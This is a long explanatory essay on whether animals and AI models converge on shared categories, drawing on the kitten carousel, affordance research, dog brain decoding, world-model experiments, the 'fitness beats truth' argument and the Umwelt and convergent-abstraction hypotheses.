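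Action also supplies information about cause and effect. Suppose a lamp is on whenever a switch is down. A person can't tell just by watching whether the switch controls the lamp or a hidden timer controls both, but can find out by flipping the switch at random times. Physiologists make a related distinction between stimulation that an animal's own movements cause and stimulation from other sources. To tell them apart, the animal needs some record of its movements as well as the sensory stream.

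Finally, action sets which differences matter. Imagine four blocks that a robot can see perfectly well:

| Block | If the robot pushes it | If the robot climbs it |
|---|---|---|
| Small and rough | It moves | The robot gets a grip |
| Small and smooth | It moves | The robot slips |
| Large and rough | It stays put | The robot gets a grip |
| Large and smooth | It stays put | The robot slips |

A robot that can only push objects needs two categories, small and large. One that can only climb them needs rough and smooth instead, and one that can do both can use all four combinations. These categories could differ even if the robots had identical cameras and recordings. Real learners may not behave this way, though, because a robot that only pushes might still keep track of texture.

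### The kitten carousel

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tried to give two animals the same visual input while letting only one control its movement. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten could walk around, and a mechanism passed its movements on to its partner, which rode along and could not walk. This is a *yoked design*, in which one subject's behaviour determines what both experience.

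Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a surface that is safe to walk on but appears to drop away on one side. The kittens that had walked distinguished the shallow side from the apparent drop, but those that had been carried showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that animals need to move themselves to develop this kind of visual skill.

In 1970 Hein and colleagues tested whether the passengers had become timid or inactive by using both conditions on the same kitten. One eye received light while the kitten walked, and the other received light while it rode. When the kitten later used the first eye, it passed the cliff test and stretched out its legs towards an approaching surface. With the other eye it failed both tests. A general reluctance to move would have affected performance with both eyes.

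Other researchers had trouble replicating the original result, and in 1988 Walk and colleagues offered a different explanation. The passenger kittens might have paid less attention to their surroundings because nothing they saw mattered to them. The researchers gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch and let others start a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups could judge depth on the visual cliff, although they had not walked. Kittens that had similar exposure to light but less to hold their attention could not. Low attention during the rides might also explain the results with one eye.

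Experiments on people followed a similar course. Held and his collaborators found that people wearing goggles that shifted their view learned to correct for the shift if they walked around, but not if they rode in a wheelchair, whether someone pushed them or they drove it themselves. Other laboratories found no difference between active and passive movement, and some people adapted without moving at all. By the late 1970s, most researchers thought that self-produced movement helped but was not essential.

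The carousel is also a limited test of categories. A kitten that walks off an apparent cliff may not have seen the drop, or may have seen it without using it to guide its steps. In the second case, the two kittens would group surfaces the same way but use the groups differently. Both kittens also had the same kind of body and would eventually be able to do the same things. The experiment therefore tests what an animal learns from controlling its movement, but not whether animals with different abilities would divide the same scene into different categories.

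### Affordances

The psychologist James Gibson introduced the term *affordance* for something that an animal's surroundings allow it to do. A pond's surface affords walking to a water strider but not to a dog. An affordance depends on both the animal and its surroundings, so two animals with identical eyes could stand in the same place and have different affordances.

James Gibson's idea fits the robots that push and climb, but it does not require an animal to learn by moving. He thought passive movement could provide the same information as active movement, because the changing pattern of light carries it either way. Eleanor Gibson, who studied how perception develops, gave the animal's own exploration a larger role. She thought infants have to learn new affordances as their bodies and abilities change.

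Karen Adolph's studies of infants support the idea that action shapes categories beyond sensory input. Babies who have learned to avoid risky drops while crawling do not automatically avoid them when they start to walk. The way they move has changed, though their eyes and brains have hardly changed. If crawling had taught them a general category of dangerous drops, they should have been able to use it at once. However, a walking baby also sees the ground from higher up, so the sensory input changes too.

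Brain imaging suggests that people represent affordances separately from other properties of a scene. In 2025 Clemens Bartnik, Iris Groen and colleagues asked people which of six kinds of movement, including walking, swimming and climbing, were possible in photographs of real places. Activity in visual areas that respond to scenes reflected these judgments, even after the researchers accounted for the objects and materials pictured. Vision networks matched people's judgments less well for affordances than for objects. Training networks on affordance labels improved the match but did not make it complete. The networks had never moved through a place, but they also differ from people in many other ways, so this gap alone can't show that acting creates the representation.

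### What dogs and people do with the same videos

Dogs have no hands and explore objects largely with their mouths, so they might group what they see into different categories than people do. In *Through a Dog's Eyes*, Phillips, Gillette and colleagues (2022) recorded 90 minutes of brain activity from each of two dogs and two people while they watched the same silent videos. The researchers filmed everyday scenes from about knee height, such as people petting dogs, dogs playing and cars passing, and cut the footage into 256 seven-second clips.

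The researchers then trained a neural network to identify what was on the screen from the brain activity. One version distinguished objects (dogs, humans and cars), and others distinguished actions. The researchers always tested the network on scenes it had not trained on, so it could not succeed by recognizing a particular clip. They compared each score with scores from shuffled labels. In the table, 50 is chance level, and 99 means the network did better than 99% of the shuffles.

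| | Three objects | Talking, eating and sniffing | Those actions plus petting and playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person | Above 99 | Above 99 | Above 99 |
| Bhubo, a boxer mix | 57 | 87 | 88 |
| Daisy, a Boston terrier mix | 43 | 60 | 76 |

The network could identify both objects and actions from the people's brain activity, but for the dogs it did better than chance only on actions. Phillips and colleagues suggest that the dogs paid more attention to what was happening than to who or what was involved.

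The difference is less clear than this summary implies. For the dogs, the network was right 61% of the time about objects and 62% or 63% about the three actions, so the contrast depends on the comparison with shuffled labels. The statistical test used 100 overlapping divisions of the same recordings, which can't show that other dogs would give the same result. The researchers removed the overall amount of motion from the brain signals, but they accept that the rhythm of the movements might still help distinguish playing from eating.

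Failing to find a category in a brain scan is also weak evidence that the animal lacks it. The videos had no smells, and dogs may rely on scent to identify other dogs and people. *Functionally analogous body- and animacy-responsive areas are present in the dog* reports on 15 dogs and 40 people who looked at still images of bodies, faces and inanimate objects. In that larger group, parts of the dogs' visual brain responded to bodies and to animate things, much as in people, so the dogs' brains do reflect some object categories.

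Even a large and reliable difference between the species would not isolate the effect of action. Dogs have two types of colour receptor and lack the small central region of the retina that gives people their sharpest vision, so the same video gives dogs and people different visual input. The two species also differ in their interests and experience. The study is compatible with the idea that bodies shape categories, but also with several other explanations.

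### World models that predict the results of actions

AI researchers can control input more precisely. A *world model* is a system that predicts how its surroundings will change, often in response to a particular action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that such a model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. Two world models of the same place could therefore keep different details and both work well.

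*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learning to predict the results of actions makes models more alike. Each model had two parts. A vision network that had finished training turned each image into a set of numbers. A second network, the predictor, learned to predict the next image's numbers from those of recent images and the actions taken. The vision networks varied, but every predictor had the same six-layer transformer design.

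The four types of vision network had learned in different ways. DINOv2, which the researchers used in four sizes, had trained on pictures alone. SigLIP had learned to match pictures with text, and MAE had learned to fill in missing parts of pictures. ResNet was a convolutional network. The researchers trained a predictor for each network in five simulated environments, with tasks that included navigating a maze, pushing a block, moving a rope and gathering loose particles.

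They then compared the predictors' internal states with those of a reference model based on the smallest DINOv2, which had been one of the best planners. They measured similarity with the mutual nearest-neighbour score, averaged over the predictors' layers. From early in training, the predictors for the larger DINOv2 networks were the most similar to the reference. Those for SigLIP and MAE started out less similar but moved closer in most environments. The ResNet predictor stayed far from the reference throughout.

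Li and colleagues also compared the vision networks directly, to check whether the predictors had merely passed on similarities between them. In most cases, agreement was lower between the predictors after one pass through the training data than between the vision networks, and it often rose again by the tenth pass. The predictors did not generally become more like their own vision networks over those passes, so the later agreement probably did not come from the vision networks. When training continued to about 50 passes, agreement rose in some cases and fell or levelled off in others.

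In a second test, the researchers joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. They trained only small adapters to connect the halves, and measured how often the combined model could plan its way to a goal:

| First half | Second half | Success in the maze | Success in the wall task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
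| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

The original DINOv2 and SigLIP models succeeded in every maze attempt and in 90% and 86% of wall-task attempts, respectively. The combinations therefore worked well in the maze but did considerably worse than the originals in the harder wall task. Li and colleagues attribute the near-total failures to MAE's weaker planning, since an adapter can't supply information that the first half never captured.

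They attribute ResNet's isolation to its architecture. That may be right, but ResNet was also the worst planner in almost every environment, so its predictor may have been different because it had learned less. They could not include ResNet in the joining test because its output had the wrong format.

The larger limitation for the question of action is that every model trained on the same actions in the same environments. The experiment shows that models with different visual starting points can become more alike as they learn to predict the effects of those actions, but it can't show that the actions were responsible. Predictors trained on the same videos without any record of the actions might have converged just as much, and models that could take different actions might have become less alike.

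### Why a general agent must know what its actions do

Some agents have no separate world model and learn directly which action to take. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that even these agents need knowledge of how the world works to be good at a wide enough range of goals.

The theorem describes the world as a finite set of states and actions. For each state *s* and action *a*, there is a probability *P* that the next state will be *s*′. The agent can see which state it is in, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change. The agent receives a goal with up to *n* steps to complete in order, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If δ is 0.1, for example, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as an optimal agent.

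Someone who knows nothing about this world can then work out *P* by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. Suppose a push moves a certain block 30% of the time. The observer offers the agent a choice between two goals: press a green button and then have the block move at most *k* times in 100 pushes, or press a red button and then have it move more than *k* times. The agent can't influence the pushes, so it should choose whichever outcome is more likely. A good agent presses green if *k* is 50 and red if *k* is 10. It switches at a value of *k* close to 30, which reveals the probability.

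An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, but the error in the estimate *P̂* has a limit:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a probability of 0.3, goals of up to 101 steps and a δ of 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth. With goals of up to 10,001 steps, it is within 0.007. Agents that handle longer goals must therefore have more accurate knowledge, although their relative error can still be large for very rare events.

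The result does not apply to an agent whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can achieve its goals perfectly even though its choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities. However, the proof requires success at only a small set of goals, and in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

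*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that can't fully observe their surroundings. In the second case, an agent whose sensor gives the same reading everywhere would still need to know the hidden probabilities, because the goals refer to the true states of the world. It could achieve a goal without being able to tell that it had. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could succeed without knowing the underlying world.

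### What the theorem leaves open about categories

An animal's goals probably fall somewhere between these two cases. A bee needs nectar, whatever the flower looks like, but it can search only by using its senses. If two flowers look the same to the bee and provide the same nectar, it has no reason to model the difference between them.

The theorem also takes the list of states as given. If the list distinguishes rough blocks from smooth ones, some goals will too, such as standing next to a rough block. Even a robot that can only push would have to tell the textures apart to achieve those goals. In the earlier example, the robots' categories differed because each robot had a narrow set of uses for the blocks. The theorem rules out that source of difference by assuming competence at goals that refer to every state.

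Two agents that know the same probabilities may organize their knowledge differently, like Alice and Bob in the theorem on natural latents. Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities from an agent's choices, not from its internal states, and make no claim about how the agent uses them.

Success at many goals also doesn't require complete knowledge of causes. Suppose two properties of a state always change together, and one causes the other within the same moment. An agent can plan perfectly if it knows how likely each combination is, even if it doesn't know which property is the cause. According to Richens and colleagues, the direction of causation would matter if the agent had to adapt when the world itself changed. Acting can provide information about causes, but an agent may not need to learn all of it to achieve its goals.

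### Differences, shared causes or more data

The view that action creates differences fits a tradition that Bosch and colleagues call pragmatist, in which a world model is a map for action, judged by its usefulness. A hunting tiger, in their example, needs to know where its prey is and what it can do about it, but doesn't need to simulate every particle. Animals with different bodies would then need different maps. The infants who had to relearn drops when they started walking are better evidence for this than the dogs, because the infants kept the same eyes and brains.

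Philosophy of mind provides another argument that action shapes categories. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss a problem from Jerry Fodor. If a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light, why does it represent dogs and not "dogs or badly lit horses"? One answer is that what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. Landau and Keren conclude that similarity scores alone can't establish what AI models represent. On this account, a climbing robot and a pushing robot might have identical similarity spaces, but the same internal state could mean "I can get a grip" in the first and merely "rough" in the second.

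Action could instead make learners more alike, by forcing each to learn what causes what. The theorem supports this for agents with many long-range goals in the same world, and the world-model experiment is at least consistent with it. Both views can be right, because action should produce differences among specialists but reduce them among generalists whose abilities overlap. For example, the robot that pushes and the robot that climbs have different categories, but both would form the same four if each gained the other's ability.

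A third possibility is that action matters only as a way to gather data. The psychologist Irving Rock argued in the 1960s that movement is important because it lets a perceiver register certain kinds of information. If so, a passive learner that received the same information would do as well. The kittens that passed the cliff test without having walked fit this view, as do the people who adapted to goggles without moving. But these experiments concern basic skills that every member of a species needs, and differences in ability would be least likely to show in such skills.

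The data-gathering view is the most optimistic one for convergence in AI systems, because a model could learn from recordings of other agents' actions without ever acting itself. None of the evidence rules this view out, but the claim that abilities shape categories directly remains largely untested, because no experiment so far has given learners identical input and different abilities.

### A yoked experiment on artificial agents

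Simulated agents make a much better yoked experiment possible, because a computer can give two learners exactly the same images. The researchers could build a world of blocks that vary independently in size, texture and colour, and let one robot explore it by pushing and climbing. They would save everything its camera recorded and every command it gave. Several other learners, with the same network design but different random starting points, would then train on this recording:

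| Learner | What it receives | What it learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Watcher | Images only | Predict the next image |
| Informed watcher | Images and commands | Predict the next image |
| Pusher | Images and commands | Reach goals by pushing |
| Climber | Images and commands | Reach goals by climbing |
| Generalist | Images and commands | Reach goals by doing either |

Comparing the two watchers would show whether a record of actions changes a learner's categories when the images stay the same. Comparing the pusher with the climber would isolate the effect of ability, since both would receive the same images and the same commands, including commands for actions they can't perform. The researchers could measure the value of choosing one's own input by letting a second explorer learn while it acts and giving its recording to a passive partner. The partner would need a different starting point,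 because identical networks trained on the same data in the same order would remain identical.

After training, the researchers would show every learner the same new blocks and compare their similarity spaces. They would also check whether a simple readout could recover size, texture and colour from each space. A pusher might discard texture entirely, or keep it but give it little weight. Only a pusher that had discarded texture would have to go back to the images to learn about climbing later.

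If action is only a way to gather data, the pusher and the climber should agree with each other about as well as two pushers with different starting points do. If abilities create differences, the pusher should arrange the blocks mainly by size and the climber mainly by texture. If action favours a shared causal structure, both should move closer to the generalist as the researchers add longer and more varied goals. This last prediction requires the properties to interact, for example by making rough blocks harder to push. Otherwise texture would be irrelevant to the pusher, however many pushing goals it had.

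Colour would serve as a control. It has no effect on pushing or climbing, but the watchers would need it to predict images. If the pusher and the climber both gave colour less weight than the watchers did, having a task would have changed what the learners treated as similar, even though they had all seen the same things.

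## Where the comparison between animals and AI fails

The learners in the yoked experiment would differ in one respect at a time, but a bee and a language model differ in origins, inputs, goals, energy supply and way of learning all at once. Some of these differences make convergence more likely among AI models than among animals, and others less likely.

### Evolved senses and assigned data

An animal's senses evolve together with its needs. Bosch and colleagues point out that mantis shrimps have 16 types of photoreceptor, while people have three for colour, and that sharp vision matters more for some ways of hunting than for avoiding predators. Species in different niches therefore tend to evolve different senses, but two species that need the same thing can each evolve a way to detect it, as bats and bees did with flowers.

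An AI model can't add a new sensor when its data leave out something useful, so AI models are less likely than animals to share a category that only some of their inputs cover. But engineers give most models similar human-made pictures and text, which makes the models more alike, and this effect is probably larger in practice.

### Reproduction and prediction

Natural selection acts on perception only through its effect on reproduction, so a perceptual error that doesn't affect survival or mating can last indefinitely. Training a model to predict its data penalizes every error, whether or not it would matter to an animal. Training therefore pushes two models that predict similar data toward shared regularities that two animals in the same place could both ignore. This pressure is weaker when models are trained for a narrow task. Bosch and colleagues give the example of networks that recognize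 dog breeds and networks that detect tumours, which use different image features although neither has the better model of the world.

The difference in origins may also affect what internal states mean. Some philosophers hold that a brain state represents whatever it evolved to indicate. On that view, a bee and a language model could have matching similarity spaces even though only the bee's states represented anything. Landau and Keren prefer an account by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which learning can also give a state its function. Shea applies it to a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a person. The copy's states would have no settled meaning at first, but would acquire it as the copy learned from its successes and failures. If Shea is right, a model's lack of an evolutionary history does not by itself invalidate the comparison.

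### Does fitness beat truth?

Step 3 of the animal argument attributes shared categories to the structure of the world. This explanation is harder to defend if evolution doesn't favour accurate perception. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that it doesn't, and compares perception to a computer desktop, where icons are useful because they hide the circuitry.

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, a paper that Hoffman co-wrote, compare two imaginary animals with identical senses. The "truth" animal works out the most probable state of the world behind each sensation, then chooses the sensation whose most probable state has the highest fitness value. The "fitness-only" animal considers every state that could have caused the sensation and averages their fitness values, weighted by probability. In their example, three foods can each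 cause either of two sensations:

| Food | Share of all food | Fitness value | Chance of sensation 1 | Chance of sensation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| B | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Sensation 1 most likely comes from food B, and sensation 2 from food C. Since B is worth more than C, the truth animal chooses sensation 1 and gains 5 on average. But sensation 2 has a one-in-five chance of coming from the very valuable food A, which raises the average gain from choosing it to 6.6. The fitness-only animal therefore chooses sensation 2 and leaves more offspring.

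Their theorem generalizes this result. Across all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, the chance that the fitness-only strategy drives the truth strategy to extinction is at least

(*n* − 3) / (*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of different sensations. This gives one third for four sensations and 98% for 101.

The theorem shows less than its name suggests. To calculate its averages, the fitness-only animal must know how common each food is and how often it causes each sensation. It uses more information about the world than its rival, which discards everything except its best guess. The theorem is therefore an argument against acting on a single best guess, and leaves open whether accurate knowledge of the world is useful. Prakash and colleagues say they put both animals in this framework only to compare them. They say perception does not really involve inference about an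 objective world, but the theorem does not prove this.

The formula also treats every pairing of the two animals' favourite sensations as equally likely. If similar states of the world have similar fitness values, the most probable state will often be a good guide to the average, and the animals will make the same choice more often than the formula implies.

In a related argument about structure, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) ask in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* how often a payoff function preserves the order of the quantity it depends on. The payoff from oxygen does not, because people can survive only when its level is between 19.5% and 23.5%. An animal with two sensations would do better to use them to separate good levels from bad ones than low levels from high ones. For ten levels of a resource and ten possible payoffs, the paper's counting method implies that only about one payoff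 function in 67,000 preserves order, and the share falls towards zero as the numbers of levels and payoffs grow.

This count includes every function in which payoffs vary at random from one level of a resource to the next. The researchers defend it as the only unbiased choice, but an animal would gain nothing from sensing a resource if neighbouring levels had unrelated payoffs. Excluding the random functions still wouldn't show that evolution favours accurate perception, because a smooth payoff that peaks in the middle, like that of oxygen, also fails to preserve the order of the resource's levels.

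An animal might need to perceive order for other reasons too. If it senses only that its oxygen level is bad, it doesn't know whether to seek more or less. In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva credits this kind of argument to Anderson (2015). *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), a paper on bees and bats, concludes that vision requires accurate internal models, even if shortcuts are enough for some other abilities.

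The conflict between fitness and truth largely disappears for a model trained to predict, because its training rewards accurate predictions directly. But accuracy is measured against the data, so a model that predicts text is rewarded for matching what people write, whether or not it is true.

### Many goals and one set of senses

The arguments for interfaces consider one payoff function at a time, but most animals have several goals. Suppose a frog needs moderately salty water for its eggs but eats larvae that live in fresh water. If its senses only distinguished water that suits its eggs from water that doesn't, fresh water and very salty water would seem the same, and the frog would have trouble finding food.

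Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, tested this idea by simulating evolution. Each agent saw each of 11 resource levels as either red or green. In every generation it made 100 choices, each under one of several payoff functions. The agent knew which function applied and chose the colour with the higher expected payoff, but it could not change which levels looked red. Agents with higher total payoffs had more offspring, and mutations occasionally changed the colour a level appeared to have. The researchers called a colour scheme accurate if a single boundary separated the red levels from the green ones.

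After 1,500 generations, an accurate scheme was the most common one in 8% of simulations with a single payoff function, 12% with five, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. In separate simulations with only two payoff functions, an accurate scheme was the most common one in 10% of simulations when the functions were nearly identical, 91% when they overlapped by about half, and 100% when they overlapped by about a tenth.

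An agent with two colours can distinguish only low levels from high ones, so "accurate" is a low standard here. But the simulated agents also converged. With 2,000 payoff functions, 82% of all agents divided the scale almost exactly in the middle.

The result depends on perception staying the same when the goal changes. If a frog saw water differently when it was hungry, it could have a separate interface for each goal. Researchers disagree about whether goals can change what people see. Berke and colleagues accept that an animal with few goals, perhaps a dung beetle, may have only an interface. An animal that could perceive along more dimensions than it had tasks could also devote different dimensions to different tasks.

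Dalla Riva provides a mathematical account of these results. For any two states of the world, *a* and *b*, let

σ²(*a*, *b*) = the average over tasks of (*f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*))²

where *f*(*a*) is the value of state *a* in task *f*. If σ² is zero, merging the two states costs nothing. If it is positive, merging them causes errors, so a system with enough capacity should keep them apart. Adding a task can make a new distinction necessary but can never make an old one unnecessary. This allows for interfaces when there is one task and accuracy when there are many.

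The argument closely resembles the claim by Huh and colleagues that training on many tasks leaves fewer suitable representations. Dalla Riva explicitly compares an animal's perceptual map to a network's shared representation, and the animal's tasks to the network's training tasks. But the theorem supports only part of the Platonic hypothesis. Like the theorem on natural latents, it does not determine how far apart the categories should be. Its standard of accuracy also depends on the tasks, and systems with different tasks may need different distinctions.

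Fine distinctions may also take much longer to evolve, or never appear. In another set of simulations, Dalla Riva gave agents enough sensations to represent all 11 states separately. About 65% of agents evolved to do so when the tasks clearly separated every pair of states. In four other families of tasks, where some pairs differed only slightly, almost none did, because merging those pairs reduced performance so little. Agents that face many tasks could therefore come to share broad categories but agree much less on detail, as researchers have found with vision and language models.

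Large models learn from data that cover far more tasks than most animals face, so this pressure should make them more alike than animals in separate niches are. But a large model's internal states have thousands of dimensions, and a language model's state for a word changes with the prompt. Large models may therefore be able to keep separate codes for separate tasks, which the agents in the simulations could not do.

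### Energy and detail

Perceiving more detail also requires more brain tissue and more time. Bosch and colleagues cite an estimate that processing the whole visual field as sharply as its centre would require a brain about ten times larger. Processing that much detail could also be too slow, since an animal needs to react to a blurred shape that resembles a predator before it can make out every feature.

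Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, use a small example to separate the penalty for holding information from the information's usefulness. A world has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the task is to name the first digit. A representation that groups 00 with 01 and 10 with 11 holds one bit of information and always gives the right answer. Another, which merges only 00 with 10, holds 1.5 bits on average but is right just 75% of the time. The simpler representation does better because it keeps the distinction the task requires. Adding further distinctions to it could not reduce its best possible score unless they carried a penalty.

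Living things need more resources to perceive more accurately. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) models fitness as depending on both perceptual errors and the resources needed to avoid them. Organisms that evolve more efficient ways to process information can make finer distinctions. But if their surroundings become more complex faster than their processing improves, the model predicts that they will stall at the threshold between crude and detailed perception.

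Engineers can give a model more computing power, so it needs to discard less of the detail that another model keeps. This favours convergence if the models receive the same detail. But tight limits can also produce convergence. People, mice and many artificial networks all have detectors for edges at particular angles, which are an efficient way to encode natural images when energy is limited. So it is unclear whether looser limits make AI models more alike overall.

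### Acting from birth and learning from recordings

Many models learn from the same recordings, which makes them more alike than animals that each gather their own experience. But models that don't act may not develop categories that agents would share, and the embodiment experiments don't show which effect is larger. Animals also have to become competent quickly, which Bosch and colleagues list among the constraints that most models lack.

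### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Bosch and colleagues combine many of these differences in their Umwelt Representation Hypothesis. They propose that a system's representations depend on its constraints, including its surroundings, sensors, goals, resources and means of acting. For an AI model, these constraints include its architecture, training data and objective. Under this hypothesis, systems develop similar representations where their constraints overlap, without necessarily approaching a single best model of the world.

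Some researchers expect *partial alignment*, in which some systems share some representations. Two people may both separate faces from other objects but differ in how they represent individual faces, while a fly may share much less with either. Systems under similar constraints should form clusters with similar representations, and these clusters can become more or less alike as the constraints change. Human brains and today's vision models may belong to one such cluster, but researchers don't yet know which other systems belong to it.

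The hypothesis also treats many differences as adaptations. The opposing view, the "Anna Karenina scenario", holds that good representations resemble each other and the differences are errors. It is named after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Bosch and colleagues reply that real differences are too systematic to be noise. Bogong moths have visual neurons that act as a star compass, and migrating birds can sense the Earth's magnetic field. Experience can also create differences between people, such as brain regions specialized for reading or Pokémon characters.

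These examples are good evidence that existing systems do not all share one representation, but weaker evidence about whether they would converge as they improved. A systematic difference is not necessarily adaptive. A small model, for instance, may always make the same mistake because it lacks capacity. Huh and colleagues also allow for differences between systems that receive different information, so a bird's magnetic sense is compatible with their hypothesis.

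Bosch and colleagues say in a footnote that they expect systematic differences to remain even with unlimited scale. More brain capacity and data, they say, would not give a bee human representations. A sufficiently large model might contain every Umwelt at once, but they predict that it would need a way to select the information relevant to a given situation. Only parts of it would then be a good model of a bee or a person.

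This reply leaves much of the Platonic hypothesis intact, because a single model that contained every Umwelt would be close to the endpoint that Huh and colleagues describe. They would also not be surprised if a bee with a larger brain failed to acquire human representations, since it would still have a bee's eyes. Bosch and colleagues consider such scenarios unhelpful for explaining the differences between actual species. That is reasonable for biology, but the Platonic hypothesis is about what systems are converging toward.

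### Agreement that fails under optimization

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, also predicts that shared pressures will produce shared abstractions, but puts more emphasis on how easily this convergence can fail. Sharks and dolphins share a body shape that depends on having a backbone. Squid also hunt in the sea, but they have no backbone and evolved a very different shape. Abstractions might similarly depend on a network's design.

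The essay's main example is an image classifier that agrees with people about ordinary pictures. If someone makes tiny changes to a picture of an apple, chosen to raise the network's confidence in another label, the network may classify it as a toaster with complete certainty. A person still sees an apple with faint noise. The network's concept of an apple matched the person's on natural pictures, but not on pictures altered to exploit the differences between the two concepts.

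Fort and colleagues reduced this problem by giving networks several versions of each picture at different resolutions and requiring consistent answers. Fooling these networks took changes that people could understand. For example, the search turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white areas as snow, and an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and adding spikes. The essay concludes that networks trained on internet pictures converge on humanlike visual concepts, but only if their design includes a constraint of this kind.

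A defender of the Platonic view could argue that the constraint may have helped the networks represent the world more accurately, because objects do stay the same when seen from farther away. The example shows that high agreement on ordinary inputs can hide large differences, but it doesn't show whether those differences would remain as models improved.

The essay raises the same concern about moral concepts. An AI system's idea of goodness might match people's in everyday cases but differ when a powerful system tries to maximize it.

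In a reply, a commenter objects that the pressures that matter are nearly universal, because every learner benefits from predicting well and using little time and memory. If these pressures are enough, convergent abstractions would be almost as general as natural ones, and even agents with different senses would share many of them. The essay itself accepts that computation always takes resources and that all learners benefit from compression.

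The objection is persuasive for basic abstractions such as solid objects, which make prediction much easier for almost any learner. It is less persuasive for the apple. The ordinary classifier also had to predict well with limited resources, but these general pressures did not give it the human concept, at least at that level of capability.

### What would separate these views

Today's vision and language models receive different information, so comparing them can't settle the dispute. A better test would give several learners the same information but different goals, architectures or energy limits, and then increase their capacity and data. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, the learners' fine structure should converge until it differs no more than it does between copies of the same learner with different random starting points. If Bosch and colleagues are right, the differences should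 level off, with learners under similar constraints remaining closest.

To test the Umwelt hypothesis, researchers would need to predict the clusters from the constraints before measuring anything, and check that learners in every cluster were good at their own tasks. Otherwise, the hypothesis could explain any agreement by a shared constraint and any disagreement by a different one. Finding clusters would not be enough, because the same data can be interpreted in more than one way. Bosch and colleagues interpret one set of simulated data both as a single successful cluster surrounded by failures and as several clusters that are each successful in their own way.

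Researchers could test the convergent abstraction hypothesis by optimizing an input until one model was as confident as possible that it showed an apple, then checking whether a second model agreed. The models should differ in both design and data, because two similar models might share the same flaw. The results would favour the Platonic view if agreement on these optimized inputs increased with capability across many designs, without engineers adding humanlike constraints, and the convergent abstraction hypothesis if agreement continued to depend on particular design features.

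### The likely effect of each difference

| How AI models differ from animals | Likely effect on convergence among AI models | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers assign their data | More likely when the data overlap, less likely when some inputs omit a property | Moderate for human-made data, weak for other sensors |
| Training often rewards prediction instead of reproduction | More likely when the models predict similar data | Weak, mostly theoretical |
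| Large models face many tasks | More likely for broad categories, uncertain for similarity order | Moderate, from proofs and simulations of simple worlds |
| Energy limits are looser | Unclear, because limits can cause both differences and agreement | Weak |
| Many models learn from recordings | More likely when they share recordings, less likely for categories that depend on acting | Weak, because no experiment has isolated the effect of ability |
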